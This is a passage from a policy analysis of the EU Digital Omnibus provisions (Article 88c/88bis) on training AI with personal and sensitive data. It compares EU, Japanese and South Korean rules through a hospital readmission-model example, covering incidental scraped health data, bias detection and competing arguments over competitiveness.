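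Data protection authorities helped start the change. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded that the law did not need a new article on legitimate interests and that the exception for sensitive data was unclear, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In an April note to the governments, the Council of the EU gave four reasons for deleting Article 88c: authorities had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interests, the GDPR does not single out technologies, it does not rank one legal basis above another, and an unconditional right to object might be technically difficult to honour.

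Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* was therefore wrong, because the deletion left developers free to rely on legitimate interests and did not last. Supporters of deregulation were unhappy with the result. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that most of the reforms had been reduced to passages in the preamble and future EDPB guidance. Later that month, a group of governments led by Germany got a planned agreement removed from the agenda, according to AAVIT, a Czech technology association that welcomed the delay.

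In September a leaked draft from Ireland, which had taken over the Council's presidency, brought the article back as 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, a European federation of teaching unions, called on governments to reject it. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a rule for one technology. The governments nevertheless included the article in their negotiating mandate of 21 October (document 14756/26).

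The article came back without the Commission's unconditional right to object. Under the ordinary right in Article 21, a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds to continue. In this respect, governments that had criticised the Commission for weakening the GDPR gave people less protection than the Commission had proposed. Cornelißen adds that the safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. On that reading, people could also object when a company relies on a contract with them, which Article 21 does not currently allow.

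The talks with Parliament have not started. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a June draft that largely keeps the GDPR's protections, but members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the mandate could still change a great deal.

### What "incidental and residual" covers

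The April note applies the terms "incidental" and "residual" to sensitive data that a developer does not set out to use but ends up with as a result of its main activity. For example, a developer scraping gardening forums to train a chatbot might collect a post in which a member says that chemotherapy has kept her from gardening. Her diagnosis is incidental because the developer did not seek it. It is also residual if it remains after the developer has excluded health forums and filtered the other data.

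Filtering cannot remove all health data from a dataset this large. If a developer scrapes 10 billion pages and one in 200 reveals something about an identifiable person's health, the dataset contains 50 million such pages. Even a filter that caught 99.9% of them would leave 50,000. If one remaining page made the whole dataset unlawful, nobody could lawfully train a large language model on the web.

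According to Cornelißen, the mandate requires the developer to delete any sensitive data it finds. If that is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching third parties. Deleting a forum post from a training set is easy, but removing its influence from a finished model can require retraining. Many developers would therefore probably keep the data out of the outputs instead, for example with a filter that blocks answers about the woman's illness. A developer that publishes its model's weights would struggle to comply this way, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

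Existing law may already allow some of this. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, draws on *GC & Others*, in which the Court of Justice held that the ban on using sensitive data applies to a search engine within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can apply to a developer that collects such data incidentally, provided that it takes measures against collecting and spreading it. Developers would have to make that argument case by case, and a court might reject it, whereas the proposed exception would at least be written into the law.

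None of this helps the company building the readmission model, which collects health data on purpose. Article 88bis alone would not be enough, because it provides a legal basis but no exception for sensitive data.

### The rule on detecting bias

A separate EU rule allows the deliberate use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. The AI Act of 2024 already permitted this for high-risk systems if other data would not suffice. Developers had to secure and pseudonymise the data, keep it from others and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Another part of the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, amends the AI Act to extend this permission to other AI systems. Governments confirmed the deal on that part in May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Data protection authorities had called for strict limits on this use.

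Suppose the readmission model misses 20% of readmissions among white patients and 35% among Black patients. Without data on ethnicity, the hospital group would see only the overall miss rate. The rule would let it use that data to find the difference.

Correcting the gap is harder to separate from ordinary training. If the model performs badly for Black patients because the training data includes few of them, the obvious remedy is to add more of their records. A developer could describe much of its data collection as correcting the gap. The necessity and deletion requirements limit this tactic, but the developer is the first to judge what is necessary.

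### The readmission model in each place

The proposed AI exemption does not cover the project, so the EU column shows the route through the European Health Data Space, which will be available from March 2029. Until then, the company would need explicit consent or a national research exemption.

| | Japan | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the project allowed? | Probably | Only if coded records are inadequate and the other conditions hold | Not under the AI exemption, but possible with a health data permit |
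| Who approves it? | Nobody in advance | The privacy commission | The national access body |
| What do patients learn? | Published information about the project | An entry in the privacy policy and a summary on the commission's website | Public information about permits and results |
| Can they refuse? | Adults generally not, under-16s in principle | No new right, and the existing one is untested | Yes, before the permit |
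| Where is the data? | With the company, under a written agreement | In a secured environment run by the hospital group or its contractor | In the access body's secure environment |
| What happens to the model after a breach? | Surcharge or corrective order, with no special rule for models | Data processing stops, and the commission may order the model's destruction | Regulators can fine the company and order deletion |

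Japan's route would be the fastest for the hospital group, which could publish a notice, sign an agreement and send the records, but it would also give the group the least warning of a mistake. In the EU, the company might wait eight to 14 months for the data and could not take the model away if it contained personal data. But an access body would have asked why the company needed a million records. Nobody asked the Royal Free that question about DeepMind until DeepMind already had 1.6 million records.

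A European company may try to avoid what the last column lists by relying on the Omnibus article on pseudonymisation, which might put well-pseudonymised records outside the GDPR for that company. For health data, the dispute over AI exemptions would then matter less than the dispute over what counts as personal data.

### The arguments over competitiveness and control

Supporters in all three places argue that their developers need more data to compete. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, promised the Omnibus would lower compliance costs and boost competitiveness. Industry groups wanted the Council to go further. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a letter published by the data and marketing federation FEDMA, urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for a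 quick deal. Aura Salla, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, predicts the opposite. Most European companies have neither the data nor the capital of their American rivals, so a general permission would help the companies that have already collected the most. Salla seems to accept part of this, since she wants European data to be a bargaining chip in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay for it. The other lead negotiator, Marina Kaljurand, doubts that Europe can become more competitive by eroding fundamental rights. Neither side can point to an official estimate. noyb complains that the Commission did not assess the effect on fundamental rights, and Germany wanted an impact assessment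 too.

The same argument is less relevant to hospital records, because no American technology company already holds Europe's patient records and the European Health Data Space will open them to companies of any size. But a hospital group that gave one company exclusive access would create the kind of advantage noyb worries about, whatever the terms of the AI exemption.

noyb calls Article 88bis "digital expropriation" and says that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That goes too far. A company relying on legitimate interests would still have to weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, adopted in November, require a lawful and clearly stated interest, a real need for the data and a balance that does not favour the people affected. If a company could achieve its aim just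 as well by less intrusive means, it fails the test before reaching the balance.

noyb is on firmer ground when it objects that the article adds no substantial safeguards, because most of those it mentions already apply. The Council's own reasoning in April supports this criticism. If Article 88c added nothing to the law, as the governments were told, its successor is either unnecessary or meant to shift the balance towards developers. The second seems more likely, since governments and companies would hardly have fought over it for a year otherwise. The shift may be small, but a regulator will find it harder to reject a use that the GDPR mentions by name. EDRi, which had welcomed the earlier deletions, opposed the new article too.

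Some opposition also comes from people who would apply the rules. In a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and from one industry. Companies can also already train without consent if they pass the legitimate interests test, so the result is better evidence of unease about the practice than of what the new article would change.

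The strength of the argument about lost utility depends on the data. Korea's government is right that blurring faces or cutting words can spoil a training set, and the scans that I-MED shared show how hard it is to remove identities from images completely. For tables of admissions and diagnoses, replacing identifiers with codes and shifting dates usually leaves enough detail. Korea's first condition handles this difference well because it requires each applicant to prove that its own data is the difficult kind. Japan's Act doesn't require the hospital group to remove patients' names first.

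### Hospital records and scraped data

Korea's exemption is for organisations that already hold the data, such as hospitals. The EU's exception for sensitive data is for developers that collect it by accident, usually from the web. Japan's exemption covers both situations, since it allows hospitals to share records and developers to collect public posts about illness.

Most health-data safeguards depend on a custodian, an organisation that knows whose data it holds and can decide who gets it, but posts scraped from the web have no such custodian.

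| Safeguard | Hospital records | Health data scraped from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people | The hospital can write to them | Usually only a general notice is practical |
| Opt-out before training | The hospital can match a refusal to a record | Websites can refuse scraping, but the people mentioned on them rarely can |
| Approval by an access body | Possible for each dataset | No custodian to withhold the data, though a regulator could review the filters |
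| Pseudonymisation | One code for each patient | Software can remove names but may miss a recognisable story |
| Trusted research environment | Keeps the only copies under control | Limits further copying, but the originals stay online |
| Testing the finished model | Possible for every patient | Possible for samples of the data |
| Removing one person | The hospital can find the record by its number | The person has to know which page to look for |

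The EDPB's draft recommends that scrapers set precise collection criteria, leave out websites that typically contain sensitive data, filter what remains and replace real data with synthetic data where possible. These measures reduce the amount of health data in a training set, but they can't give the woman on the gardening forum a choice, because the developer does not know she is there.

An exemption for scraped data should not extend to custodians. The usual justification is that the developer can't find or contact the people concerned, but a hospital has its patients' addresses. The EDPB's draft excludes an organisation's own data, and the Council's limit to incidental data has a similar effect. Article 88bis, however, applies to any personal data, so a school or shop with years of records could invoke it even though it could easily ask its students or customers.

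Records can also move from one group to the other. Researchers accidentally published UK Biobank volunteers' data along with their code, and a developer scraping code-sharing sites could have collected it. In the EU, the developer would probably call that data incidental. In Japan, lawyers would have to argue over whether leaked records count as publicly available. Custodians could give developers digital fingerprints of leaked files, so that a scraper could recognise and skip exact copies without anyone sharing the records again.
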